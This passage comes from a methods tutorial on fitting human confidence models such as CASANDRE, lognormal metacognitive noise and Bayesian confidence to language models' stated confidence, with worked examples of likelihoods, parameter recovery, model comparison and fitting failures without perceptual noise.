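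Fitting so many separate thresholds is hard. Guggenmos notes that Shekhar and Rahnev's search for the most likely thresholds often got stuck, so they instead set each threshold to match the observed share of high ratings.

### Uncertainty about one's own noise

CASANDRE, short for "confidence as a noisy decision reliability estimate", traces metacognitive noise to a different cause. To know how far to trust a decision value, an observer has to know how noisy their perception is, and may misjudge it. *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* gives the confidence variable as

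V_c = |V_d − C_d| / σ̂_d

where V_d is the decision value, C_d is the decision criterion and σ̂_d is the observer's estimate of their own noise. (The bars give the distance for either choice.) The observer reports high confidence if V_c exceeds a confidence criterion, C_c. The estimate σ̂_d varies between trials, and the size of this variation is the observer's meta-uncertainty.

Suppose the true noise is 0.5 and the decision value is 1 away from the criterion. A correct estimate of the noise gives V_c = 2, an estimate of 0.4 gives 2.5, and one of 0.625 gives 1.6. If the distance is 0.2, the same estimates give 0.4, 0.5 and 0.32, so the scatter again grows with the signal.

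The two models can be hard to distinguish. V_c exceeds C_c exactly when |V_d − C_d| exceeds C_c × σ̂_d. If σ̂_d is lognormal, this product is a lognormal threshold, as in Shekhar and Rahnev's model. The models' predictions differ when the true noise changes between conditions, for instance when some images are blurred. Under CASANDRE, the thresholds should then move outwards as the observer notices the extra noise, whereas thresholds with a fixed average would not shift.

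CASANDRE doesn't require a physical stimulus. The same study applied it to choices between lotteries, using the difference in their subjective value as the input. That makes it easier to adapt to language models, since most test questions have no measurable stimulus strength.

### Bayesian and heuristic confidence

Guggenmos's link function describes a Bayesian observer with added bias and noise. A Bayesian observer's confidence is the probability that its choice is correct given the evidence. Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, tested whether people's confidence works this way. Eleven people decided which of two categories an oriented shape belonged to and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The experimenters varied the shapes' contrast or elongation to set six levels of reliability, and each person completed 4,320 test trials.

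In one task, the categories had average orientations of −4° and 4° and a standard deviation of 5°. If someone perceives an orientation of x with noise σ, the log odds for the category on that side are

2 · 4 · |x| / (σ² + 5²)

A perceived tilt of 6° gives a probability of 84% when σ is 2° but only 59% when it is 10°. In the other task, both categories were centred on horizontal, with standard deviations of 3° and 12°. Noise should affect the choice as well as the confidence in this task, because an ideal observer picks the wider category for tilts beyond 5.9° when σ is 2° and beyond 12.6° when σ is 10°.

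Adler and Ma fitted 75 models from six families. In the fixed model, confidence depends on the perceived orientation but not on σ. In the linear and quadratic models, the boundaries between responses move with σ or σ², so the models resemble the Bayesian observer without computing a probability. Adler and Ma scored each model on its predictions for trials left out of the fit, and treated a score difference above 5 as very strong evidence.

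| Better model | Worse model | Difference in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Fixed | 2,265 | 498 to 4,253 |
| Linear | Bayesian with noise | 1,398 | 571 to 2,644 |
| Quadratic | Bayesian with noise | 1,167 | 858 to 2,698 |
| Precision and probability | Fixed | 3,059 | 758 to 5,528 |
| Linear | Precision and probability | 3,478 | 2,211 to 5,020 |

People therefore took their own uncertainty into account, but not in the way Bayesian confidence requires. Letting the Bayesian observer misjudge its own noise improved its fit, but the quadratic model still fit better, by 362. The result also held when people gave their choice and confidence separately. Adler and Ma treat their linear and quadratic models as benchmarks that a better-motivated theory should match, without claiming that the brain uses either rule. They also can't rule out every possible Bayesian model.

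The model in the last two rows makes confidence a weighted average of precision, 1/σ², and the probability of being correct. It resembles the visibility heuristic, in which people feel more confident when they see a stimulus clearly, whether or not the clarity helps them choose, but it measures clarity by the noise in the feature being judged. A more direct test of the heuristic would vary something like brightness while keeping the evidence for each answer the same.

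### Counterparts in a language model

Applying these models to a language model requires substitutes for the stimulus, the perceptual noise and the decision value.

| Model | Stimulus | Perceptual noise | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guggenmos | Items with a known strength of evidence for each answer | Variation in answer-logit difference between items of equal strength | Answer-logit difference |
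| Lognormal thresholds | Any two-option questions | Not needed if the logits are available | Answer-logit difference |
| CASANDRE | Items at several levels of reliability, such as clear and blurred images | Spread of the answer-logit difference at each level | Answer-logit difference, which the model would divide by its estimate of that spread |
| Visibility heuristic | Items that vary in clarity without favouring either answer | Spread of the answer-logit difference at each clarity | Answer-logit difference, with clarity as a second input |
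| Bayesian confidence | Items that vary separately in strength and reliability | Spread of the answer-logit difference at each reliability | Log odds of being correct, given the answer-logit difference and the reliability |

In one task from Kumaran and colleagues, a model saw two patches of visual noise and said which had the higher contrast. They created many images with the same difference in contrast but different random patterns. The model's logits varied across these images, and this variation served as a substitute for the perceptual noise within an observer.

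The substitution is imperfect because a visible feature of the image causes the variation here, whereas perceptual noise in a person is unrelated to anything in the stimulus. The same feature could also affect stated confidence directly, and its effect would then wrongly appear in the fit as metacognitive noise or extra insight.

The fit is simpler when the experimenter can read the answer-logit difference, because there is no hidden y to integrate over. For noise at report, the likelihood is just f_m(r | r*(y)). The scale factor in the link function, π / (√3 σ_s), also loses its original meaning. The two-option softmax is the unbiased link function with this factor equal to 1, or σ_s ≈ 1.81. For a language model, σ_s is therefore a unit of measurement, like the temperature T in recalibration, and setting it to zero to represent an absence of noise would make the factor undefined.

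Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the answer-logit difference behaves like a decision value. If it does, a larger difference should mean a greater chance of being right among images of equal stimulus strength. The size of the difference should also grow with stimulus strength on correct answers and shrink on wrong ones, because a strong stimulus leads to an error only when noise pushes the decision value just past zero. Qwen2.5-VL-7B met both predictions. In the contrast task, the slope of size against stimulus strength was 8.08 for correct answers and −1.11 for errors. Three other models gave similar results, except that Gemma 3 12B's errors in the contrast task showed no clear slope.

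The pattern also appeared when Qwen judged which of two cities had more people, with the population ratio as the stimulus strength. It was right on only 61.8% of 50,000 pairs. With blurred scenes of several objects, the answer-logit difference still predicted correctness, but its size didn't shrink on errors as the blur decreased. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the decision value or their model of the task caused this mismatch.

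These results don't show that the answer-logit difference is a Bayesian probability. Adler and Ma warn that a study that varies stimuli along one dimension can't separate the strength of the evidence from the probability of being correct, since both rise together. Kumaran and colleagues accept that this limitation applies to their tasks. They propose varying the strength and reliability of the evidence separately, as Adler and Ma did with people.

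The experiment that came closest to modelling a report showed Qwen its contrast judgements again and let it withhold them. The prompt told it to abstain if an answer had less than a 60% chance of being correct. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, although 91.2% of those were right. This is a large bias, because the model applied a far stricter threshold than the one in the prompt.

The model's decisions were also noisy. On 91.6% of trials, they matched a rule that withholds the answers with the smallest answer-logit differences. Kumaran and colleagues describe this as close to optimal. But if the rule withholds the same share of answers as the model did, chance alone would produce 78% agreement, and about a third of the answers the model kept would not have been among its most confident. The threshold also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The model withheld nearly every answer under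 stricter prompts and almost none under more permissive ones, so the researchers settled on 60%.

A limited search found no study that had fitted Guggenmos's model, CASANDRE or the lognormal model to a language model's stated confidence. Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues (2026), in *metasignal*, present a Python package that estimates meta-noise from the lognormal model and meta-uncertainty from CASANDRE, and mention AI systems as a possible use. They validated it only on human data, and it requires tasks with two categories.

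Two studies of language models fitted parts of such a model. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) modeled confidence ratings from 1 to 6 using ordered thresholds. A fuller version that also allowed for differences between trial sequences failed because Llama 4 never gave a 6 in 12,000 trials and Gemma 3 27B gave a 1 only three times. The predictors included the experimental condition and whether the answer was correct, but not an internal probability (p), so the fit doesn't separate noise in the answer from noise in the report.

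*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) analysed yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 models on six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models seemed to share one scale of difficulty and to differ mainly in their threshold for saying yes. In Guggenmos's terms, most of the difference between models would be bias. On all six benchmarks, the link between confidence and performance collapsed once the researchers removed the questions on which every model agreed.

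## Fitting the models and comparing them

A fit can return precise parameter values even when the formula is wrong, the search stopped too early or the data contain almost no information about those values. Working in a fixed order catches most of these errors:

1. Write the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed reports for given parameter values.
2. Fit the parameters from several starting points.
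3. Simulate reports from known parameters and check that the fit recovers them.
4. Fit the real data.
5. Compare the candidate models.
6. Check the winner's predictions against the raw reports.

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) is a beginner's guide to this kind of work. In a BJKS Podcast interview, Wilson goes through the rules in order, and the recovery tests come before data collection, when one can still change the experiment.

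### The likelihood of a rounded report

To give a likelihood, the log-odds curve needs a third parameter for how widely stated confidence (c) varies around its expected value at each internal probability (p). Suppose that, before rounding, the log odds of c follow a logistic distribution centred on the curve, with spread s. In the worked example (a = 1.5, b = 0.4), the centre at p = 0.90 is 2.379, and we set s to 0.5.

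If the language model reports only multiples of five, a stated 90 stands for any value between 0.875 and 0.925, which is 1.946 to 2.512 in log odds. The probability of a 90 is the part of the distribution between those limits:

P(90) = logistic((2.512 − 2.379) / 0.5) − logistic((1.946 − 2.379) / 0.5) = 0.566 − 0.296 = 0.27

The same calculation gives the probability of every other report at p = 0.90.

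| Report | Probability |
|---|---|
| 75 or lower | 0.09 |
| 80 | 0.07 |
| 85 | 0.14 |
| 90 | 0.27 |
| 95 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.07 |

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all reports in the data. Each report of 90 at p = 0.90 adds ln 0.27 = −1.31.

The height of the distribution at 90, a common substitute for the area around it, depends on the units. It is 0.48 per unit of log odds but 5.4 per unit of c, so the same report would add −0.73 or +1.68 to the log-likelihood. Neither figure is comparable with the likelihood of an ordered-threshold model, which consists of probabilities. Using heights also fails on common data. A report of 100 has infinite log odds, where the height is zero, so one such report rules out every parameter value. If a language model always reports 95, the height there can grow without limit as s shrinks towards zero.

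The grid has to match the values the language model reports. On a strict grid of fives, a report of 92 has a probability of zero. To allow for occasional reports between the fives, one can assume that the language model rounds to fives with probability g and to whole numbers otherwise. With g = 0.9, the probability of a 90 falls slightly to 0.25, and the probability of a 92 rises from zero to 0.007. Merging values into wider bins is simpler, but Guggenmos points out that binning discards information and leaves open whether the bins should have equal widths or equal numbers of reports.

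Some models have no formula for the probability of each response. Shekhar and Rahnev (2023), in *How Do Humans Give Confidence?*, compared 14 models of human confidence, including five without such a formula. For those five, they simulated a million trials at each set of parameter values and used the share of trials that ended in each response as its probability.

### Starting points

A fitting program adjusts the parameters until the likelihood stops rising. It may stop at a local peak, where any small change worsens the fit even though a distant set of values would improve it. Models that mix a default report with a graded one are prone to this. For example, a search that starts with a default of 95 may settle there without trying 90.

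Guggenmos reduces the risk of getting stuck at a local peak by trying a coarse grid of values and starting the search from the best of them. Shekhar and Rahnev repeated each fit five times and kept the fit with the highest likelihood, but some searches still failed. Several of their models contained a simpler one as a special case, so the larger model's best fit could never be worse. But in 111 of 685 such comparisons (16%), the larger model had the lower likelihood, probably because its search got stuck at a local peak. Starting the larger model's search from the simpler model's solution avoids this.

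### Recovering known parameters

Parameter recovery tests whether the parameters could be estimated accurately from the data if the model were true. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* describes it in four steps: estimate parameters from real responses, simulate new responses from those parameters, fit the model to the simulated responses, and compare the two sets of estimates. If no real responses have been collected yet, plausible parameter values can replace the first set of estimates. For a language model, the simulation should use the expected values of p, the planned number of questions and the same grid of reports as the real experiment.

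The spread of p matters as much as the number of questions. With s = 0.5 and 500 questions, the fitted slope b has a standard error of about 0.04 if the log odds of p have a standard deviation of 1. If the questions are so alike that this standard deviation is only 0.2, the standard error rises to 0.19. The estimate for a true slope of 0.4 could then fall anywhere between about 0 and 0.8. Rounding makes the estimate slightly worse.

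*A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior* warns that a fit can look realistic and still fail to recover the model's parameters, and that it may recover one parameter but not another. Three of Shekhar and Rahnev's models had parameters that recovered poorly, and each of the three contained at least two kinds of noise whose effects could partly resemble each other. In a language model's data, the share of default reports and the slope of the graded reports could be confused in the same way, since a high share and a low slope both flatten the averages.

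A high correlation between true and recovered values does not guarantee accurate recovery. If true slopes of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 are recovered as 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the correlation is perfect, but the differences between the slopes have shrunk by half. Guggenmos therefore measured recovery by the slope relating recovered values to true ones. He also checked the recovered values themselves, which would reveal a constant offset.

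Model recovery tests whether the comparison can identify the model that produced the data. Researchers simulate data from each candidate model, fit all the candidates to each simulated dataset, and count how often the comparison selects each one. *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* ran 200 such simulations, each with as many simulated participants as the real experiment had.

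A win is weaker evidence for a model that also wins often on data generated by other models. In an example from *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, model 1 won on all the datasets it had generated, while model 5 won on only 30% of its own. But a win for model 5 meant a 97% chance that it had generated the data, compared with 54% for a win by model 1, which often won on other models' data.

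### Several datasets and repeated questions

Pooling datasets can create a slope that no single dataset has, just as it can create a correlation. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard test, a line through the two pairs of averages has a slope of 0.87 in log odds.

The simplest remedy is to fit a and b separately for each dataset. With many datasets, another option is to assume that a and b vary around a common average, and to estimate that average and the variation together. This makes the estimates for small datasets more stable. With only three or four datasets, the variation is hard to estimate, so separate fits are safer.

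Repeated reports on the same question need an extra term. If i is the question and j the repeat,

logit(c_ij) = a + b · logit(p_i) + u_i + e_ij

where u_i is an offset shared by all the reports on question i and e_ij varies from one sample to the next. The likelihood averages over the possible values of u_i, because nobody observes it. The fit then separates scatter between questions from scatter between samples.

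Leaving out the offsets u_i makes the results look too precise. Suppose there are ten reports on each of 100 questions, and half of the variance around the curve comes from the offsets. The 1,000 reports determine the curve only about as well as 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 182 independent ones would. If fitting the offsets is impractical, one can resample whole questions with replacement, refit the curve each time, and use the variation in the results as the margin of error.

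### Error in the measured p

The log-odds curve treats p as exact, but an estimate from repeated samples contains error. Some questions have a high measured p only by luck, and their stated confidence is lower than a truly high p would produce. The opposite happens at the low end, so the fitted slope is too flat:

fitted b = true b × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true log odds of p and E is the variance of the measurement error.

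Suppose that the true log odds of p for the worked curve average 1.39 (p = 0.80), with a standard deviation of 1. Near p = 0.80, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 0.79 in log odds.

| Measurement of p | Error in log odds | Fitted a | Fitted b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| 100 samples | 0.25 | 1.53 | 0.38 |
| Ten samples | 0.79 | 1.71 | 0.25 |

When p is estimated from ten samples, the error in the estimate makes the language model appear to compress its internal probabilities much more than it does. The error also adds scatter around the curve, so the fit would overestimate the noise in the model's stated confidence, c. A variable related to p, such as question difficulty, can also seem to influence c because it carries information about the true p that the estimate missed.

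More samples reduce the problem. One can also split the samples for each question into two halves and calculate the log odds in each. The slope is then the covariance of logit(c) with the log odds from one half, divided by the covariance between the log odds from the two halves. Because the errors in the two halves are independent, they drop out of both covariances. Token probabilities contain no sampling error, but a token probability taken from the wrong prompt, as in Kim and Kang's bare context, has a systematic error that no such formula can correct.

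### AIC, BIC and held-out questions

A model with more parameters can follow chance features of the data, so a higher likelihood doesn't make it the better model. Two common criteria add a penalty for the number of parameters, k. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where ln L is the highest log-likelihood and n is the number of trials. Lower values are better. The AIC estimates how well a model would predict new data, whereas the BIC approximates how probable the model is if all the candidates were equally probable beforehand.

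In a hypothetical example, a language model gives 1,000 confidence reports, each a multiple of five from 50 to 100. The log-odds curve has three parameters (a, b and s), and the ordered-threshold model has 11 (a slope and ten thresholds).

| Model | k | ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds curve | 3 | −1,420 | 2,846 | 2,861 |
| Ordered thresholds | 11 | −1,395 | 2,812 | 2,866 |

The threshold model is better by AIC and the curve is better by BIC. The threshold model lowers −2 ln L by 50, and the penalty for its eight extra parameters is 16 in the AIC but 8 × ln 1,000 ≈ 55 in the BIC. The improvement in fit is small in practical terms, since the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the observed report rises only from 24.2% with the curve to 24.8% with the thresholds.

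More data could settle the disagreement. If 2,000 trials showed the same improvement per trial, the total improvement would be 100 points and the BIC's extra penalty would be only 61, so both criteria would favour the thresholds. With data already collected, model recovery can show which criterion more often picks the true model in a design like this one. Sometimes the choice makes no difference, as when Adler and Ma reached the same conclusion about human confidence with every comparison metric they used.

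Both criteria assume independent trials. If the 1,000 reports came from 100 questions, one could argue for using n = 100. The BIC would then be 2,854 for the curve and 2,841 for the thresholds, which would reverse their order. Neither n = 100 nor n = 1,000 is right when reports on the same question are correlated.

Cross-validation compares models without requiring researchers to choose a penalty for flexibility. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* fitted models of human confidence to four fifths of each person's trials, calculated the log-likelihood of the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been used as the test set. A model that fits noise in the training trials predicts the test trials badly, which lowers its score.

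For language models, holding out whole questions is better than holding out individual trials. If reports on the same question appear in both the training and test sets, a fitted model with an offset for each question can score well by memorising the offsets. All reports on a question and its close paraphrases should therefore go in the same set. Holding out a whole dataset is a harder test, which shows whether a and b apply to a new kind of question.

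### Fourteen models of human confidence

Shekhar and Rahnev's comparison is a large-scale example of these methods. They used three existing datasets in which people chose between two answers in a visual task and rated their confidence. Guggenmos also used the tilted-patch data.

| | Letters | Tilted patch | Moving dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | More Xs or Os? | Tilted left or right? | Moving left or right? |
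| People | 59 | 20 | 45 |
| Trials per person | 3,500 | 2,800 | 1,600 |
| Levels of difficulty | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Confidence levels in the fit | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The candidate models included standard signal detection, the lognormal-threshold model, CASANDRE and Bayesian confidence. Other models included evidence that arrives after the choice, or used separate evidence for the choice and the rating. In the positive-evidence model, confidence depends only on the evidence for the chosen answer. The weighted-visibility model adds the strength of the stimulus to the evidence, whichever answer the person chose.

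Shekhar and Rahnev first tested model recovery on 50 simulated datasets per model. By AIC, the average probability assigned to the true model was 0.65 for the letters design, 0.88 for the tilted patch and 0.77 for the moving dots. By BIC, the averages were 0.40, 0.75 and 0.66, because BIC too often favoured the models with the fewest parameters. They therefore relied mainly on AIC. The results suggest that a good design needs several levels of difficulty and many trials.

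The models were compared in two ways. The first adds up each model's AIC over all the people, which assumes that everyone follows the same model. The second is a random-effects analysis, which lets people follow different models and estimates how common each one is.

The lognormal model had the best total AIC for the letters and the tilted patch. It also had the highest estimated frequencies, 0.43 and 0.48. For the moving dots, it fell to sixth place, and the positive-evidence model, which had been near the bottom on the other two datasets, came first with a frequency of 0.59. The weighted-visibility model came close to the best model in both datasets with several levels of difficulty. It was 163 AIC points behind on the tilted patch and 268 behind on the moving dots, but the 95% intervals for both differences included zero.

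Confidence ratings on wrong answers help explain the reversal. People grew less confident in their errors as the tilted patch became easier to see, as the lognormal model predicts. But they grew more confident in their errors as the dots' motion became clearer, which the lognormal model can't reproduce. Shekhar and Rahnev suggest that people could easily see how random the motion was and used this as a cue for their confidence. The weighted-visibility model can reproduce both patterns, depending on how much weight it gives to the strength of the stimulus.

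The positive-evidence model matched the ratings on wrong answers for the moving dots. On the other two datasets, however, it produced an M-ratio of about 0.5 for everyone, whereas real people's M-ratios varied widely. Although the model had won one of the three comparisons, Shekhar and Rahnev conclude that it is untenable without additional mechanisms.

They then combined lognormal noise with the visibility cue. The combined model had the best AIC for the moving dots, 215 points ahead of the positive-evidence model. On the tilted patch, it was 68 points behind the lognormal model, but this difference was not significant. Based on these results, they tentatively support both metacognitive noise that grows with the signal and a visibility cue that affects confidence but not the choice.

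The support is tentative partly because they built the combined model after seeing where the others had failed, and tested it on the same data. It also came slightly behind the positive-evidence model on the moving dots in the random-effects analysis (0.38 against 0.41). In tests on individual people, the added lognormal noise significantly improved on standard signal detection for only 67 of the 124 participants.

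The quality of the search also affected the ranking. An earlier study had found CASANDRE and the lognormal model equally good on the tilted-patch data. When Shekhar and Rahnev used a better search algorithm, the lognormal model's AIC improved by about six points per person and CASANDRE's stayed the same, which put the lognormal model ahead.

### Checking the winner against the raw reports

The best of several models may still be a poor one. *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin, 2017) argues that researchers should also simulate each model with its best-fitting parameters and check whether it produces the behaviour they want to explain. A model that can't produce that behaviour is falsified by the data, even if it ranks above the others.

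Suppose the log-odds curve performed best in a comparison, and a language model has answered 200 questions with p close to 0.90. The predictions come from the probabilities calculated above, and the observed reports are invented.

| Report | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 75 or lower | 18 | 0 |
| 80 | 14 | 60 |
| 85 | 27 | 0 |
| 90 | 54 | 20 |
| 95 | 73 | 120 |
| 100 | 14 | 0 |

The average report is 89 in the predictions and 90 in the data, but the individual reports fall into two clusters that the curve can't produce.

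The simulation should have as many trials as the real data. Shekhar and Rahnev plotted z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate), which should give a straight line under standard signal detection and a curve under lognormal noise. But in the letters data every model, including standard signal detection, reproduced the curve reasonably well, so the plot couldn't help to choose between them. This probably happened because extreme ratings were too rare to measure accurately.

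For a language model's stated confidence, the following patterns are worth checking.

| Pattern | What to compare with the simulation | Possible cause of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite values | Share of each stated number | Uneven thresholds or a default |
| Clusters | Histogram of c within a narrow band of p | A mixture of default and graded reports |
| Ceiling | Highest c when p is almost 1 | An upper limit on stated confidence |
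| Confidence in errors | Mean c on wrong answers at each level of difficulty | A cue such as the apparent clarity of the question |
| Right and wrong answers | Mean c for each at the same p | Information in c that p lacks, or error in p |
| Repeated reports | Spread of c for one answer, and between answers with the same p | Noise assigned to the wrong source |
| New tasks | Reports on a dataset left out of the fit | Values of a and b that apply to one task only |

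Comparing right and wrong answers is especially useful because it tests an assumption that all the response curves share, which is that c depends only on p and random scatter. If that is true, right and wrong answers with the same p should receive the same average confidence. If they don't, changing the curve or thresholds won't fix the problem. Either the model needs a second input or the experimenter needs to measure p better.

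Any large dataset will show some statistically significant mismatch, so the size of the mismatch matters more than its p-value. An error of one point in the average report may be harmless, but a missing cluster would change how a user should interpret the reported confidence. An experimenter who adds a term to the model to correct a mismatch should test the revised model on new questions, because the term was chosen to fit the answers to the old ones.

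## Where fitting fails without perceptual noise

Psychophysical models can estimate perceptual noise only if responses to the same input vary. With greedy decoding, a language model normally gives the same answer each time, but fitting software still returns a noise estimate.

There are no known fits of these models to a language model's stated confidence (c), so most of the failures caused by a lack of perceptual noise have to be worked out from the formulas, using invented numbers. Published evidence covers two points: Guggenmos had problems when he simulated people with very little perceptual noise, and Kumaran and colleagues designed their experiments around the absence of this noise in language models.

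### Choices that never vary

Guggenmos's fit estimates perceptual noise from the choices alone. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and a stimulus gives evidence of 1 for the right answer, an error requires noise below −1. The probability of this is 16% when σ is 1 and 0.003% when σ is 0.25. The loss for each answer is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, in units called nats, and the fitted σ is the one with the lowest total loss. One error adds 1.8 nats at σ = 1 and 10.4 nats at σ = 0.25.

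When a language model sees the same image 100 times, its answers are either all right or all wrong. If they are all right, the total loss keeps falling as σ approaches zero, and the search stops only at the lowest value the software allows. If they are all wrong, the loss keeps falling as σ grows. In both cases, the estimate of σ doesn't measure anything inside the model.

Using 100 different images of equal strength gives a more plausible result. Suppose the model is right on 90 of them.

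| σ | Cost of a right answer | Cost of an error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00003 | 10.4 | 103.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 3.8 | 39.9 |
| 0.78 | 0.11 | 2.3 | 32.5 |
| 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.8 | 34.0 |

The best-fitting value is 0.78, because smaller values make the ten errors too improbable. But this estimate reflects differences between images, not perceptual noise. If the images were repeated, the same ten would produce an error every time and the other 90 never would, whereas perceptual noise would make every image produce an error on about 10% of repeats.

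Repeating images also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. If a model sees ten images ten times each and always gets one image wrong and the rest right, the fit again gives σ = 0.78, but only ten of the hundred answers are independent.

### Confidence that tends to certainty

Guggenmos's link function divides the size of the decision value, |y|, by the perceptual noise, σ_s. Without biases, the log odds of c are π|y| / (√3 σ_s). For |y| = 0.5, this gives:

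| σ_s | Stated confidence of an unbiased observer |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 73% |
| 0.50 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 97% |
| 0.10 | 99.99% |

As σ_s approaches zero, any evidence implies certainty. Suppose a language model states 85% confidence at this decision value. If σ_s is 0.90, the model looks overconfident, and the fitted multiplicative evidence bias (φ_m) is 1.72. If σ_s is 0.10, the same stated confidence looks very underconfident, and φ_m is 0.19.

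A person's choices can be used to estimate σ_s, but a language model's repeated answers and answer-logit difference can't. The confidence reports alone can't determine σ_s and the two evidence biases either, because halving all three leaves every predicted confidence unchanged.

Guggenmos thinks a similar problem led to confusion between readout noise and bias when he fitted simulations with low perceptual noise. Without readout noise, almost every rating would have been near the top of the scale, leaving few real differences to fit. Recovering the evidence from the ratings also becomes less precise when σ_s is very small. The confusion appeared only when metacognitive noise exceeded about 0.3, so low perceptual noise alone did not cause it.

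### Item differences that look like metacognitive noise

Any feature of the questions that affects confidence but is missing from the fit will look like metacognitive noise.

Suppose a language model follows the response curve from the worked example, logit(c) = 1.5 + 0.4 · logit(p), but adds 0.5 to the log odds when a question mentions a famous person and subtracts 0.5 when it doesn't. At an internal probability (p) of 0.90, it states 95% on the first kind of question and 87% on the second. If half the questions are of each kind, a fit that includes only p gives an estimate of metacognitive noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, even though nothing about the reports is random. A fit that also included the missing feature would predict each report exactly.

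Repeating each trial can separate random scatter in the reports from scatter caused by differences between questions. If greedy decoding gives the same report every time, all the scatter comes from differences between questions. If the experimenter instead holds the answer fixed and samples the report, random variation adds to the scatter. For example, if reports on questions with p near 0.90 had a variance of 0.30 in log odds, and repeated reports on one answer had a variance of 0.05, a sixth of the scatter would be random and the rest would come from features of the questions.

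The same problem affects experiments with people. Guggenmos points out that researchers often generate a new random pattern for each trial, so difficulty varies even when they intend to keep it constant. He suggests using an image filter to measure how strongly each pattern supports each answer. With a language model, the experimenter can also repeat the same trial, starting a new conversation each time so that no memory of earlier repeats carries over.

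### Likelihoods with no upper limit

If a language model repeatedly reports 95, a fit that scores each report by its probability density keeps improving as the spread narrows. The example below uses a normal distribution centred on 0.95 with standard deviation s, and ignores the fact that confidence cannot exceed 1. The last column treats each 95 as a rounded value between 0.925 and 0.975.

| s | Log of the density at 0.95 | Log of the probability of a rounded 95 |
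|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.08 | −0.96 |
| 0.01 | 3.69 | −0.01 |
| 0.001 | 5.99 | 0.00 |

Each tenfold reduction in s raises the log density by 2.3 per report, without limit. The log-probability of a rounded report can't exceed zero, so it stops rising once the distribution fits inside the rounding interval.

This can happen even when only some reports are 95. In a model that mixes a default with graded reports, the default can narrow around 95 while the graded part covers the other reports. If 60 of 100 reports are 95, each tenfold reduction in the default's spread improves the AIC by 276 points but barely changes the predictions. A model comparison would then favour whichever candidate had the narrowest spike at 95.

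Perceptual noise usually prevents this failure when the observer is a person. It spreads out the decision values, so the predicted ratings vary even if metacognitive noise is zero. If the experimenter reads the answer-logit difference directly, there is no perceptual noise to have this effect. Even for people, perceptual noise doesn't prevent the failure if the fitted response curve is flat, because every decision value then leads to the same rating.

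### Why sampling is no substitute

Raising the temperature makes a language model's answers vary, but it does not substitute for perceptual noise, because sampling adds randomness only after the model has computed the logits. Perceptual noise alters the evidence itself, so it distorts both the choice and the confidence rating. When sampling happens to select the less probable option, only the written answer changes. The logits still favour the other option, and when the model rates its answer, it can process the question again and detect the mismatch.

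Suppose a model assigns 0.80 to one of two options on every question, and this preferred option is right 80% of the time. Each option is equally often the correct one. Under greedy decoding, accuracy is 80%, and confidence that followed p would be the same on every question, so it couldn't identify any errors. Sampling at a temperature of 1 gives:

| Written answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
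| Preferred option | 64% | 16% |
| Other option | 4% | 16% |

Accuracy falls to 68%, which corresponds to a d' of 0.94. Suppose the model reports high confidence whenever the sampled answer is its most probable option. It does so for 94% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer would need a d' of about 3.0 to produce those ratings, so the M-ratio is 3.2. Yet the model has no more information about the right answer than it did under greedy decoding. Its ratings only indicate whether sampling picked the most probable option, and keeping only the high-confidence answers restores the original 80% accuracy.

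This matches the usual interpretation of an M-ratio above 1, which Liu and colleagues describe as confidence that draws on information beyond what drove the choice. Servajean and Servajean note that information gained between the choice and the rating can raise the rating's sensitivity above the supposed optimum. A person might similarly press the wrong key and notice it. When a language model's answers are sampled, a high M-ratio may therefore reflect the model noticing a slip in its output rather than understanding the limits of its knowledge.

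Experiments need to test whether language models detect such slips. Servajean and Servajean found that all nine of their M-ratios were below 1, but they asked for the answer and the rating together and did not compare sampled answers with greedy ones.

When a reasoning model samples its hidden reasoning, the random draws happen before the final answer, so they can change both the answer's logits and the later confidence report. This makes them closer to perceptual noise, although the model may still reread its reasoning and spot a mistake.

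Cacioli pointed out that temperature also changes which answer the confidence refers to. Cacioli's later analysis used corrected accuracy labels and measured how much information log-probabilities carry about correctness. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, this measure varied by no more than 0.027 for three models but by 0.103 for Llama-3-Base. Any noise estimate made by raising the temperature would therefore depend partly on the temperature chosen, the measure and the model.

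### Varying the image instead

Kumaran and colleagues obtain variation by changing the input. They keep the strength of the evidence in the images fixed but vary nuisance features, irrelevant details such as the exact noise pattern or the position of a shape. They use the resulting variation in the answer-logit difference as a substitute for perceptual noise.

Their benchmark is statistical decision confidence, a framework from computational neuroscience. It defines confidence as the probability that a choice is correct given the decision value. If the answer-logit difference behaves like an observer's decision value, it should show four signatures:

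| Signature | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Choice curve | The model chooses an answer more often as the evidence for it grows |
| Signed evidence | The answer-logit difference shifts steadily from one answer to the other as the evidence does |
| Correctness at fixed strength | Among equally strong stimuli, a larger difference goes with a higher chance of being right |
| Folded X | As stimuli get stronger, the size of the difference rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones |

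The choice curve and signed evidence show only that the model's logits follow the stimulus. A rough preference score could produce both. The other two check whether variation between equally strong images behaves like noise in a decision value.

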